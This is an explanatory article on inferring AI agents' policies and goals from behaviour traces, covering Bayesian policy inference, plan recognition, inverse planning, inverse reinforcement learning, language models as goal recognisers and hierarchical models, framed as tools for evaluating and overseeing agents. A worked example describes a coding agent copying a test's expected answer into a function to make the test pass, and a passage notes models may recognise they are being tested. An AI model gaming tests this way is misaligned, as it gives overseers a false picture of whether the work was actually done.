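# Inferring high-level policies from behaviour traces of AI agents

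## What is a policy, and what does a trace show of it?

Policy inference is the attempt to work out, from a record of what an agent did, how it decides what to do. The agent may be a poker player, a driver, a robot, or a language model that writes and runs software. Economists and computer scientists have worked on versions of the problem for decades, under names such as opponent modelling, plan recognition and imitation learning. One of the oldest methods, "fictitious play", dates from 1951. Each player in a game counts how often the other has made each move and treats those frequencies as the other's strategy (Albrecht and Stone, 2017, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*).

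Language-model agents have made the records far longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI systems), presents a tool for reading such records. It examines one evaluation run in which an agent had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The run came to almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The main agent made some 554 tool calls and started sub-agents 79 times, and the sub-agents' work accounted for 89% of the tokens. Even ordinary evaluations produce a lot of text. The Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* mentions thousands of records, each equivalent to dozens of pages.

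A run's final score is a poor substitute for reading the run. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 runs of coding agents and found 60 pairs of agents whose success rates were within one percentage point of each other. All 60 pairs differed measurably on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked, such as how often they ran tests. When the researchers split runs of the same agent in half and compared the halves, they found a difference that large only 6.4% of the time.

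### States, actions and traces

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit the files in a software project and run commands. Suppose someone gives it a bug report and asks for a fix. The *state* is the agent's situation at a given step, which in this example consists of the current files, the bug report and the output of the last command. A full description would include the whole run so far, because a language model also reads its own earlier messages, but the example leaves that out for now. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in that state, such as searching the code for a function's name or running one test.

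A *behaviour trace*, or trace, is the ordered record of the states an agent encountered and the actions it took. Many papers call it a trajectory. For a language-model agent, the trace is a *transcript* of its messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies, plus its written reasoning if the developer kept it.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that policy $\pi$ assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. The rule need not exist as a written instruction, and the agent need not be able to state it. A policy covers every state, including the many that a given run never reaches, so a trace shows little of it, only one action per visit to the few states the run reached. If the coding agent ran the tests after its only edit, the observer knows that the probability of doing so was above zero, but not whether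 it was 0.3 or 1.

The policy also belongs to the whole deployed system, which includes both the model and the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its recognised edits with a dedicated editing tool under a generic harness, and 92.4% under Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. A habit that an observer attributes to the model alone may therefore come from the harness.

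### Policies that select other policies

We usually describe a programmer's afternoon in routines, such as reproducing a bug, patching it and testing the patch, rather than command by command. *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2002) formally defines a routine by four parts: the states in which it can run, the states in which it may end, the probability of stopping in each of those, and a rule for selecting actions in the meantime. For example, "reproduce the bug" can run wherever there is a bug report and a project that starts up. It may end once a script has triggered the reported error, and until then its rule mostly selects writing and running small scripts.

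An *abstract policy*, also called an option or a skill, has the same four parts but selects other policies, each of which runs until it stops. For example, "fix the issue" selects "reproduce the bug", then "patch", then "test", then perhaps "patch" again. Stacking such levels gives a *policy hierarchy*, with single actions at the bottom and the overall strategy at the top.

The levels make a trace harder to read because the next action depends on which routine is running, and the trace does not record that. Suppose the coding agent has just opened the file that contains the fault. Its next action is probably to write a script if it is in the middle of "reproduce the bug", but probably an edit if it is in the middle of "patch", even though the files, the report and the last output are identical in both cases. Bui and colleagues point out more generally that once a hierarchy has two or more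 levels of policy above the single actions, the current state usually no longer determines the probabilities of the next action, even if every policy in the hierarchy depends only on the current state.

Naming routines requires an *abstraction*, a mapping that gives several detailed states, actions or stretches of time one common description. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorts each turn of a bug-fixing run into five phases: searching and reading files count as localising the fault, creating or running a reproduction script as reproducing, editing a project file as fixing, running tests as verifying, and installing packages or submitting the answer as other. A test run is labelled "verify" whether the tests passed or failed, so the label omits the result, which a reader might want. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, use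 a finer vocabulary of 10 actions and 46 sub-actions. An abstraction can also compress time. Bui and colleagues describe a "lifted" model, which keeps only the policies from a chosen level upwards and represents the world only at the moments when a policy of that level ends. Forty commands by the coding agent might become three steps.

### What an observer may want to know

"What is this agent doing?" can mean at least five things, and each has its own test of a right answer.

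| Question | For the coding agent | What would count as a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do next? | Will it run the tests or edit again? | The predicted actions match those in runs the observer has not seen |
| What is it after? | A working program, or only a passing test? | The goal named is the agent's actual goal |
| Which routine is it in? | Is it reproducing, patching or testing? | The labels are right and the boundaries fall where one routine really gives way to the next |
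| What general strategy does it follow? | Does it always reproduce a bug before editing? | The predictions still hold after the situation changes |
| Why does it act this way? | Does it run tests because the instructions demand it? | The predictions still hold when the supposed reason is taken away |

*Goal recognition* addresses the second question. *Plan recognition* is broader. According to *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (2022), it covers both the goal and the full ordered set of actions the agent has taken or will take to pursue it. Bui and colleagues use *policy recognition* to mean inferring which policies the agent is following now, at every level of the hierarchy.

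An inferred goal is easy to check, at least in the laboratory, because the experimenter set the true one. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) counts a case as correct if the true goal is among those the method ranks as most likely. It also reports how many goals the method returned on average, because a method that always returned every candidate would always be counted as correct. Inferred routines are harder to check, because often the only labels come from a *judge model*, a language model asked to label or interpret the transcript. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement between judges, or between repeated passes of one judge, does not make the labels valid. Establishing validity requires comparing the labels with ground truth, which usually means an expert's validated judgement.

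The natural way to test an inferred strategy is to run it from new starting positions. In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019) inferred policies from a few demonstrations of simple grid games, then ran them from starting positions not in the demonstrations. They scored the policies by how often they won, assuming that the demonstrator played optimally. That is a reasonable measure for a game, but it would not detect when a policy wins in a different way from the demonstrator, which matters to an observer trying to understand an agent.

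A method that answers one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. Frequency counts like those used in fictitious play can predict an agent's next command quite well without revealing its goal. Bui and colleagues deliberately leave reward and optimal behaviour out of their model so that it can track an agent that performs its task badly. The model can identify the agent's routine, but it does not explain why the agent would want to carry it out.

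### Bayes' rule for policies

Suppose the observer has drawn up a list of candidate policies. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one after seeing a trace $\tau$ with states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$:

$$P(\pi \mid \tau) \;\propto\; P(\pi)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$P(\pi)$ is the prior, the probability the observer gave the policy before seeing anything. The product is the probability that the policy would have selected the observed actions in the states where the agent took them. The observer divides each result by the sum of all the results to turn them into probabilities.

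The formula needs no term for the environment, such as the chance that a test fails, provided the observer can see the states. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (2026) writes the probability of a complete history as the product of the probability of the first state, the probabilities of the actions, and the probabilities with which the environment moves from one state to the next. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so the other terms are the same for every candidate and cancel.

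In this example with invented numbers, an observer considers two policies an agent might be following. Under "reproduce first", the agent usually triggers a bug before editing the code, while under "patch first" it usually edits the code immediately. The observer starts by treating the two policies as equally likely, then sees three actions.

| Observed action | Probability under "reproduce first" | Probability under "patch first" | Belief in "reproduce first" afterwards |
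|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the function named in the report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Edits the function without having run anything | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Runs the full test suite | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |

The search is equally likely under both policies, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The early edit is four times as likely under "patch first", while the test run is three times as likely under "reproduce first". With a prior of 0.5 for each policy, multiplying the prior by the likelihoods gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "reproduce first" and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12 for "patch first". The probability of "reproduce first" is therefore 0.09 / 0.21, or about 43%. This result also depends on the prior. An observer who knew that three in four agents of this make reproduce first would put the probability at 69% after the same three actions.

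The observer can also use these beliefs to predict the agent's next action. If the tests fail, and the agent would now write a script with probability 0.7 under "reproduce first" and 0.1 under "patch first", the observer weights these probabilities by its beliefs in the two policies, 43% and 57%, and expects a script with a probability of about 36%. Silver and colleagues select actions from such a weighted average. Their prior gives more weight to policies built from fewer and simpler parts, which matters a great deal when there are only one to five demonstrations and an unlimited number of possible policies.

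*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) proves that, in the long run, an observer using the rule will make predictions as close to correct as one likes if the agent keeps to one policy, that policy is on the observer's list, and no candidate starts with a probability of zero. The observer may still not learn which policy the agent is following. In one of the paper's examples, two candidate players both cooperate until the other side defects. After that, one switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Once the observed player has switched, it will defect forever under either candidate, so no further observation can distinguish them.

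Of these conditions, a coding agent is most likely to break the first. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of an agent that switches at random between a policy of always taking action A and a policy of always taking action B. Once the observer has seen both actions, each candidate's product contains a zero, so the rule can no longer assign probabilities to the candidates. Much the same happens when an agent moves from reproducing to patching and the observer's candidates are single routines. The remedy, which Bui and colleagues use, is to make each candidate a whole hierarchy that includes the switches between routines.

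### Watching, probing and looking inside

In the worked case, the observer took the trace as it came, which left the odds close to even. The observer can instead build a *probe*, a situation in which rival hypotheses predict different actions. Suppose the observer prepares a project whose tests all pass despite the bug, and estimates that an agent following "reproduce first" would begin with a script with probability 0.9, and one following "patch first" with probability 0.05. If the agent begins with a script, that single action raises the observer's belief in "reproduce first" from 43% to 93%.

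Probing an agent may influence it in unintended ways, as Albrecht and Stone note in discussing agents that choose their moves to draw out information about others. They describe methods that weigh the value of what a move might reveal along with its effect on the later interaction. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. Badertdinov and Golubev name this as a limitation of their data, which all came from one benchmark, so the habits they measured may partly be specific to benchmarks.

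Watching and probing are both ways to infer a policy from behaviour. The alternative is to inspect the model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers that training fixed) and its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). That requires access that outside observers often lack, and a way of interpreting what they find. A model's written reasoning is also behaviour, though it can seem to show the internals, because it is text that the observer has to interpret like any other output.

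Behaviour alone is often enough to identify an agent. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised each of 111 agents by eight features of its commands, such as the share spent on reading files and how often it switched between kinds of action. They left out success rates and tool names. Using these profiles, they identified the right agent on a separate set of software projects 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. They acknowledge that some of this accuracy may come from differences in the tasks the agents faced. They did not read the agents' reasoning, and they treat the profiles as low-level signatures of the deployed system, making no claim about its problem-solving strategy.

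## How can an observer work out the goal behind a run of actions?

A profile of an agent's commands can identify the agent without revealing its goal. To infer the goal, the observer also needs information about how actions achieve goals. The earliest goal recognisers took this information from a catalogue of plans written by a person. Later ones generate the plans with a planning program, and some recent ones rely on what a language model learned in training.

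### Plan libraries

A *plan library* lists the plans an agent might follow in some domain, with the steps that make up each one. Kautz calls a library an "event hierarchy" when it also records which plans are special cases of others. For the coding agent, a library might contain "fix the issue", whose steps include running the tests and editing a file, and "review a colleague's change", whose steps include running the tests and writing a comment.

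In Kautz and Allen's 1986 theory, the recogniser looks for the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for everything the agent did. If a coding agent runs the tests and then writes a comment, a review explains both actions, so the recogniser doesn't need to suppose that the agent is both fixing a bug and answering a question. But if the agent has only run the tests, a fix and a review each explain the trace with a single plan. The recogniser can conclude whatever the two plans have in common, but it cannot rank them, even if the agent does a hundred fixes for every review.

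Charniak and Goldman (1991) added the missing probabilities in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*. Their model has a store of facts about the world and rules for building a Bayesian network, a graph of variables joined by conditional probabilities. Evaluating the network gives the most probable plans. If a test run is equally likely during a fix and during a review, observing one leaves the hundred-to-one ratio of fixes to reviews unchanged, so the probability of a fix is about 99%.

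Somebody still has to write the library and supply the probabilities. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) that probabilistic recognisers of this kind either take the probability of each action under each goal as given or estimate it from a large set of recorded behaviour. Neither method helps much when the agent is in a situation that nobody has catalogued or recorded.

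### Using a planner instead of a library

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It needs a description of the domain, which states what each action requires, what it changes and how much effort it takes. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) uses such a description in place of a library of plans. A rational agent would follow one of the plans that reach its goal with the least effort, so the method keeps a candidate goal only if at least one of these plans contains the observed actions in the right order. Other actions may come in between, so the trace can have gaps.

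To test a candidate goal, the planner finds the lowest cost of any plan that reaches it, then the lowest cost of any plan that reaches it and includes the observed actions. If the two costs are equal, the goal stays on the list. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts in room A and could be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. Some shortest routes to I and K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the observer rules out C.

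In tests where the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of about 20 words, an average of 10 words remained possible after the observer saw a tenth of the actions, and two after it saw half. However, the method does not rank the remaining words, and it can rule out the agent's true goal if the agent wastes a single step.

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, fixed both faults a year later. Write $O$ for the observed actions and $\bar{O}$ for any course of action that does not contain them in order. The odds of the observed actions, if the agent has goal $G$, are

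$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\bar{O} \mid G)} = \exp\{-b\,[\,c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O})\,]\}$$

Here $c(G,O)$ is the lowest cost of any plan for $G$ that includes the observed actions, and $c(G,\bar{O})$ is the lowest cost of any plan that does not. The positive number $b$ sets how strongly the agent prefers low-cost plans. An unmodified planner can compute both costs, so each candidate goal takes two planner runs.

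Suppose the coding agent has copied a test's expected answer into the faulty function. Its goal could be just to make that test pass (A) or to make the function work for every input (B). The step counts below are invented and cover the whole plan. Without copying the answer, the agent has to repair the function properly, which takes 8 steps under either goal. Copying shortens the plan for A but lengthens the plan for B, because the agent will have to remove the copied answer later.

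| | Goal A: the test passes | Goal B: the function works |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with the observed actions | 6 | 10 |
| Cost without them | 8 | 8 |
| Difference | −2 | +2 |
| Odds of the observed actions, with b = 1 | 7.39 | 0.14 |
| Probability of the observed actions | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Each probability in the last row is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Bayes' rule then applies as it did for policies. With equal priors, the probability of goal A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88.

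A lower $b$ describes a less rational agent, one that follows expensive plans more often. The same actions then reveal less about its goal:

| b | Probability of A, if A and B start equal | Probability of A, if A starts at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

As $b$ approaches zero, the observer's beliefs approach the prior. In the right-hand column, an observer who sets $b$ to 1 concludes that the agent is probably gaming the test, while one who sets it to 0.5 concludes from the same trace that it is slightly more likely that it is not.

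Comparing against plans that lack the observed actions also lets the method distinguish between goals that the 2009 test would treat alike. Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent on a grid that can move only horizontally or vertically and whose first move is up. Three possible goals lie above it, one directly overhead, one to the left and one to the right. Moving up is on a shortest route to all three. An agent heading for the left or right goal could also have started sideways without taking a longer route, but an agent heading for the goal overhead could not. The method therefore rates the goal overhead as the most likely.

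In another example, an agent takes an indirect route to goal E on an 11-by-11 grid. Its moves don't fit a shortest path to any of the six candidates, so the earlier method would have rejected all six goals. The newer method ranks A, B and C highest for the first three steps, then C and D after step 7, and E alone after step 11.

The formula uses only the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, which can distort the odds. If four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives even odds, although counting the plans would give three to one against those actions. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this, but argue that the approximation is reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and either the best plan of each kind is unique or the two best plans differ in cost.

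Tests of the method covered six domains. On the word-spelling task, with a planner that always finds an optimal plan, the true word was always among the top-ranked ones. On average, six words tied for first place when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, and about one when it saw them all. Each problem took between 20 and 35 minutes. A quick planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but its top-ranked words never included the true one when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, and included it only 73% of the time when the observer saw them all. The quick planner did better on a network-intrusion task, where the observer had to determine which servers a hacker was attacking and how. It took about five seconds and always had the true attack among its top-ranked answers.

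In both tasks, and in two of the other four, the researchers sampled the observed actions from optimal plans, so the agents were perfectly rational, which is the best case for the method. The two domains with less efficient agents had only two or three candidate goals each.

Plan libraries are still useful, even with planning, because an expert's catalogue is a good source of domain knowledge. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) shows how to translate a library into a planning domain, which makes library-based recognition a special case of planning-based recognition. The 2010 method requires a known starting state and actions whose outcomes are certain. Ramírez and Geffner later extended it, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, to actions with chance outcomes and states that the agent can only partly observe.

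### Inverse planning and human judgement

People infer goals from actions constantly, and Baker and colleagues asked whether they do it in much the same way. Their term for the calculation is *inverse planning*. For each candidate goal, a model works out the expected cost of every action in every state, then assigns higher probabilities to cheaper actions:

$$P(a \mid s, G) \propto \exp\{b\,Q_G(s,a)\}$$

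$Q_G(s,a)$ is minus the expected cost of reaching $G$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $b$ has the same role as before. This gives a policy for each goal, so the observer can apply Bayes' rule one action at a time. The method demands more than the planner method because, as Ramírez and Geffner note, the observer has to compute and store a value for every action, state and goal, and the trace can't have gaps.

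Baker and colleagues compared three models, which they introduce with the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. The first model assumes a single fixed goal, so it can explain her turn only as erratic behaviour, with a low $b$. The second allows the goal to change after any action, so she may have changed her mind. The third allows a subgoal on the way, such as posting a letter. The researchers also tested a rule of thumb that takes the goal to be whichever object the agent moved towards in its latest move.

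In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares. Three letters marked the possible goals, and a wall with or without a gap stood in the way. The researchers told the participants the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the other two experiments, people judged the goal at an earlier point in the path and predicted where the dot would go next.

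The changing-goal model matched the ratings in the first experiment best, with $b$ at 2 and a one-in-four chance of a new goal after each action. It also matched finer patterns in the ratings. While the dot was going round a solid wall on a route that suited both A and B, people rated the two about equally, and one step beyond the wall was enough for them to decide between the two. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, people who saw the dot go round the wall rated B much lower early on. They were apparently considering what the dot would have done if B had been its goal.

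These experiments measured agreement with human judgement, not accuracy about an agent's real goal. The participants also knew the possible goals and had been told that each dot was pursuing one. Later models infer a wider range of things. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023) reports that inverse planning can closely match people's judgements of others' beliefs, preferences, costs and habits.

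People may not always reason this way, though. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, showed people examples of an agent's actions and asked them to predict what it would do in other states. Depending on the setting, participants appeared either to reason from the agent's apparent goal or to expect it to repeat what it had done in similar states.

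### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many agents are better described by what they prefer than by a single end state. A coding agent may favour small edits and avoid slow test runs whatever bug it is fixing. A *reward function* represents such preferences by assigning a number to each state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the behaviour in the traces would be the best, or nearly the best, choice.

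The usual way to make the search manageable is to describe each state by a few features, such as whether the tests have run, and give each feature a weight. The reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features. In the maximum-entropy version, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the probability of a whole trace $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\exp\Big\{\sum_{t} w \cdot \phi(s_t)\Big\}$$

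Here $\phi(s_t)$ lists the features of the state at step $t$, $w$ lists their weights, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the exponentials over every trace the agent could have produced. This form applies when each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. Two traces with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trace about 2.7 times as likely. The formula closely resembles the planner method, in which Ramírez and Geffner assume that a plan's probability falls exponentially with its cost.

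To fit the weights, the observer adjusts them until the observed traces are as probable as possible. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w \log P(\tau \mid w) = \sum_t \phi(s_t) - \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The slope is the feature totals in the observed trace minus the model's expected totals. If the agent ran the tests more often than the model predicts, the weight on testing goes up. With many traces, the fit is complete when the model's expected totals equal the observed averages. "Maximum entropy" means that, of all the distributions over traces with those averages, this one requires the fewest further assumptions.

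In the simplest case, the coding agent can finish a job with or without running the full test suite, and the two kinds of run are otherwise alike. If it runs the suite in eight jobs out of ten, the weight $w$ on testing must satisfy $e^w / (1 + e^w) = 0.8$, so $w = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. The agent behaves as if testing were worth 1.39 units of reward. Many other reward functions can fit the same traces, and the method's choice among them is not evidence of which one the agent has, if it has one at all.

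A fitted reward is most useful for predicting what the agent will do in new states, since the observer can plan with it. But imitation learning, which predicts an action directly from actions in similar states, can work better. Lage and colleagues compared it with inverse reinforcement learning in simulations. Inverse reinforcement learning was more accurate on a random grid world, where a reward function could describe the agent's policy perfectly. Imitation learning was more accurate on a simulator of HIV treatment and on a small version of Pac-Man.

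### Language models as goal recognisers

All of these methods need a formal description of the domain or enough recorded behaviour to stand in for one. A language model has already learned a good deal about trucks, kitchens and software, so it might recognise goals without any preparation. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) tested this. "Zero-shot" means that the models received no worked examples and no special training. Each model received the formal rules of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, and had to give every goal a likelihood.

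The problems came from four standard planning domains. In Blocks World, the agent stacks blocks, and the observer had about 20 candidate goals. Campus had two. Driverlog, where drivers and trucks deliver packages, and Dock-Worker Robots had about seven each. Plans in Dock-Worker Robots averaged more than 50 actions. The baseline was a landmark method of the kind described earlier. It finds the actions that every plan for a goal must contain, then scores the goal by the share of those actions that the observer has seen.

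The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all four domains. A tie for first place again counts as correct if it includes the true goal.

| Share of the actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 67 | 47 | 44 | 3 |
| 30% | 59 | 69 | 37 | 32 | 7 |
| 50% | 69 | 77 | 45 | 36 | 7 |
| 70% | 87 | 86 | 55 | 38 | 21 |
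| 100% | 99 | 97 | 79 | 45 | 25 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, seems to beat the landmark method on sparse evidence, partly because it names more goals. With a tenth of the actions, it put an average of 4.9 goals in first place, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also calculated precision, which gives partial credit when the true goal shares first place with others. On that measure, the landmark method led by 39% to 28% with a tenth of the actions, but GPT-OSS-20B led by 94% to 89% with the whole trace. The number of goals named also explains why GPT-5.4 appears to get worse between 10% and 30% of the trace. Its average answer shrank from 4.6 goals to 2.0, so it included the true goal less often, but its precision rose from 15% to 22%.

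GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same with a tenth of the actions as with all of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relies on general knowledge about which goals are plausible and fails to update on the actions it observes. Its perfect accuracy on Campus, which they cite as a sign that world knowledge is enough when there are only two familiar goals, is weak evidence. With a tenth of the actions, GPT-4o named an average of 1.9 of the two goals, and an answer that names both is always correct. The lack of improvement on harder domains is more persuasive. On Dock-Worker Robots, its accuracy fell from 36% to 25% as the trace became complete.

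A direct test would replace the familiar names of objects and actions with meaningless ones and see whether accuracy drops. Earlier studies have done this for planning, and performance dropped sharply. Gusmão and colleagues leave the same test of goal recognition for future work, so it isn't yet clear how well GPT-OSS-20B would do without familiar names. They also can't explain why that model did so much better than GPT-5.4, which was OpenAI's frontier model at the time. One possible reason is that GPT-OSS-20B generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4.

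The models' written explanations were often unreliable. In one case, GPT-4o claimed that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, when several did. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes mistook a halfway state for the finished one, possibly in part because the researchers had not told the models that actions could be missing. The prompt also asked for the explanation after the scores, so an explanation could only justify a score already given.

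### When the goal is missing, mistaken or one of several

Every recogniser described here needs someone to supply the possibilities, either as a list of goals or, in inverse reinforcement learning, as a list of features. Leaving one out can change the answer completely. In the example of the copied test answer, suppose the agent might also have had a goal C, to show its user that the test is too weak, which takes 5 steps with the copied answer and 9 without. With $b$ at 1 and equal priors, C gets a probability of 50%, A falls from 88% to 44%, and B gets 6%. An observer who had not thought of C would have had no sign that a goal was missing, because the copying was already quite likely under A.

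The assumption of near-rational action is easier to relax, but lowering $b$ only allows for random slips, not for an agent that acts sensibly on a false belief. The maze models of Baker and colleagues assume that the agent knows the whole maze. If the dot had not noticed the gap in the wall, going round the wall would be no evidence against B, but the models would still treat it as evidence. Similarly, a coding agent that rewrites a function by hand may want to avoid the existing library, or it may not know that the library is there. Baker and colleagues sketch a broader model in which the observer infers beliefs along with goals. This removes the error, but the observer must then infer both from the same trace.

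Agents also pursue several goals at once. A planner can handle this if the observer lists each combination as a goal of its own, as Ramírez and Geffner did for hackers who might carry out up to three attacks. The list grows fast, since ten separate goals make 1,023 combinations and require 2,046 planner runs, two for each combination. Goldman et al. (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, instead modelled how an agent carries out its plans, including plans whose steps it interleaves, so evidence for each plan could build up over the whole sequence of actions.

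If the agent has one goal at a time but may switch, the observer has to decide how quickly to discount old evidence. In the changing-goal model of Baker and colleagues, early actions count almost as much as recent ones when the probability of switching is near zero, and only the most recent actions count when it is near one. Neither setting suits a coding agent that moves from reproducing a bug to patching it, because its immediate aim has changed while its larger aim has stayed the same.

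## How does a hierarchical model recover policies at several levels at once?

In the Abstract Hidden Markov Model, which Bui and colleagues published in 2002, each level of the hierarchy has its own current policy and its own rule for when that policy stops, so an agent's immediate aim can change while its larger aim stays the same. The observer starts with a policy hierarchy and, after each observation, works out how probable each policy is at each level, from the next action up to the overall strategy.

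The main example is an agent walking through a building with eight rooms, each a grid of five by five squares. The building has a north wing and a south wing, a door between the wings, and four outside exits. The hierarchy follows the floor plan. In each room the agent can follow one of four policies, each leading to a different door. Each wing has three policies, one for each way out of the wing. The top level has four policies, for leaving the building by the north, west, south or east exit.

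### Policies that stop from the bottom up

Bui and colleagues define a policy as $\pi = \langle S, D, \beta, \sigma \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of applicable states, $D$ is the set of destinations, $\beta(d)$ is the probability of stopping at destination $d$, and the selection function $\sigma(s,a)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

For "leave this room by the north door", $S$ is the 25 squares of the room and $D$ is the squares just outside its doors. Every stopping probability is 1 because the policy ends as soon as the agent leaves the room, even through the wrong door. Reaching a destination can therefore be a success or a failure, and the model treats both the same way. After a failure, the policy one level up selects another policy from the agent's new position.

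An abstract policy may stop only when the lower-level policy it selected has stopped:

$$P(\text{level } k \text{ stops}) = \begin{cases} \beta_k(s_t) & \text{if level } k-1 \text{ has just stopped} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the probability that the current policy at level $k$ stops, and it is zero in any state that is not one of that policy's destinations. Single actions are at level 0 and always stop after one step. So at every step, all the policies up to some level stop and all those above it continue, which means the highest level that stopped is enough to identify every policy that ended. The lowest policy still running then selects a new policy for the level below, which selects one for the level below that, and so on until the next action is chosen.

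For the coding agent, "fix the issue" can't end while "patch" is running. When "patch" ends, "fix the issue" may continue and select "test". If only a command has ended, "patch" continues and selects the next command.

### Two levels in a worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an agent in a smaller building is heading for either the north or the west exit, and the exit policies select door policies directly. An agent heading for the north exit selects the north door of its room with probability 0.9, and one heading for the west exit selects it with probability 0.2. An agent heading for the north door steps north with probability 0.8 from any square, and one heading for another door does so with probability 0.3.

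To find how likely a step north is under each exit policy, the observer averages over the doors:

$$P(\text{north step} \mid \text{north exit}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$$

$$P(\text{north step} \mid \text{west exit}) = 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.40$$

If the two exits start out equally likely, one step north gives the north exit a probability of 0.75 / 1.15, or 0.65.

The agent is still following the door policy it selected at the start, so the observer can't account for a second step north by multiplying by 0.75 and 0.40 again. The probability of two steps north is 0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.585 if the agent wants the north exit, and 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.200 if it wants the west exit. The probability that the agent wants the north exit is now 0.585 / 0.785, or 0.75. An observer who treated each step as a new choice of door would get 0.78, and the error grows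 with the number of steps. After four steps north, that observer would get 0.93 instead of the correct 0.81.

The observer gets both levels from the same calculation by keeping track of each combination of exit and door:

| | Before any step | After one step north | After two steps north |
|---|---|---|---|
| North exit, by the north door | 45.0% | 62.6% | 73.4% |
| North exit, by another door | 5.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
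| West exit, by the north door | 10.0% | 13.9% | 16.3% |
| West exit, by another door | 40.0% | 20.9% | 9.2% |
| **Total for the north exit** | 50.0% | 65.2% | 74.5% |
| **Total for the north door** | 55.0% | 76.5% | 89.7% |

The belief about the door changes faster than the belief about the exit because the steps are direct evidence about the door but only indirect evidence about the exit.

The example also shows why a hierarchy makes behaviour look non-Markov, meaning that the current state alone doesn't determine the probabilities of what happens next. The first step is evidence about the door, so an agent whose first step was north will step north again with probability 0.68, while an agent that reached the same square by a first step in another direction will step north with probability 0.43.

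### Why the levels separate

The north exit accounts for 82% of the cases in the table where the agent is heading for the north door, whether before any step (45.0 of 55.0), after one (62.6 of 76.5) or after two (73.4 of 89.7). An observer who already knew the agent was heading for that door would therefore learn nothing more about which exit it will take from watching it walk there.

Bui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the observer knows which policy is running at level $k$, the state in which it started and the time at which it started, then the policies above level $k$ are independent of the policies below it and of the current state:

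$$\pi^{>k} \perp \pi^{<k} \mid \pi^{k},\; s^{\text{start}}_k,\; t^{\text{start}}_k$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and $\pi^{<k}$ here includes the current state. The policies above level $k$ can affect what happens below it only by selecting the policy at level $k$ and determining where and when it starts.

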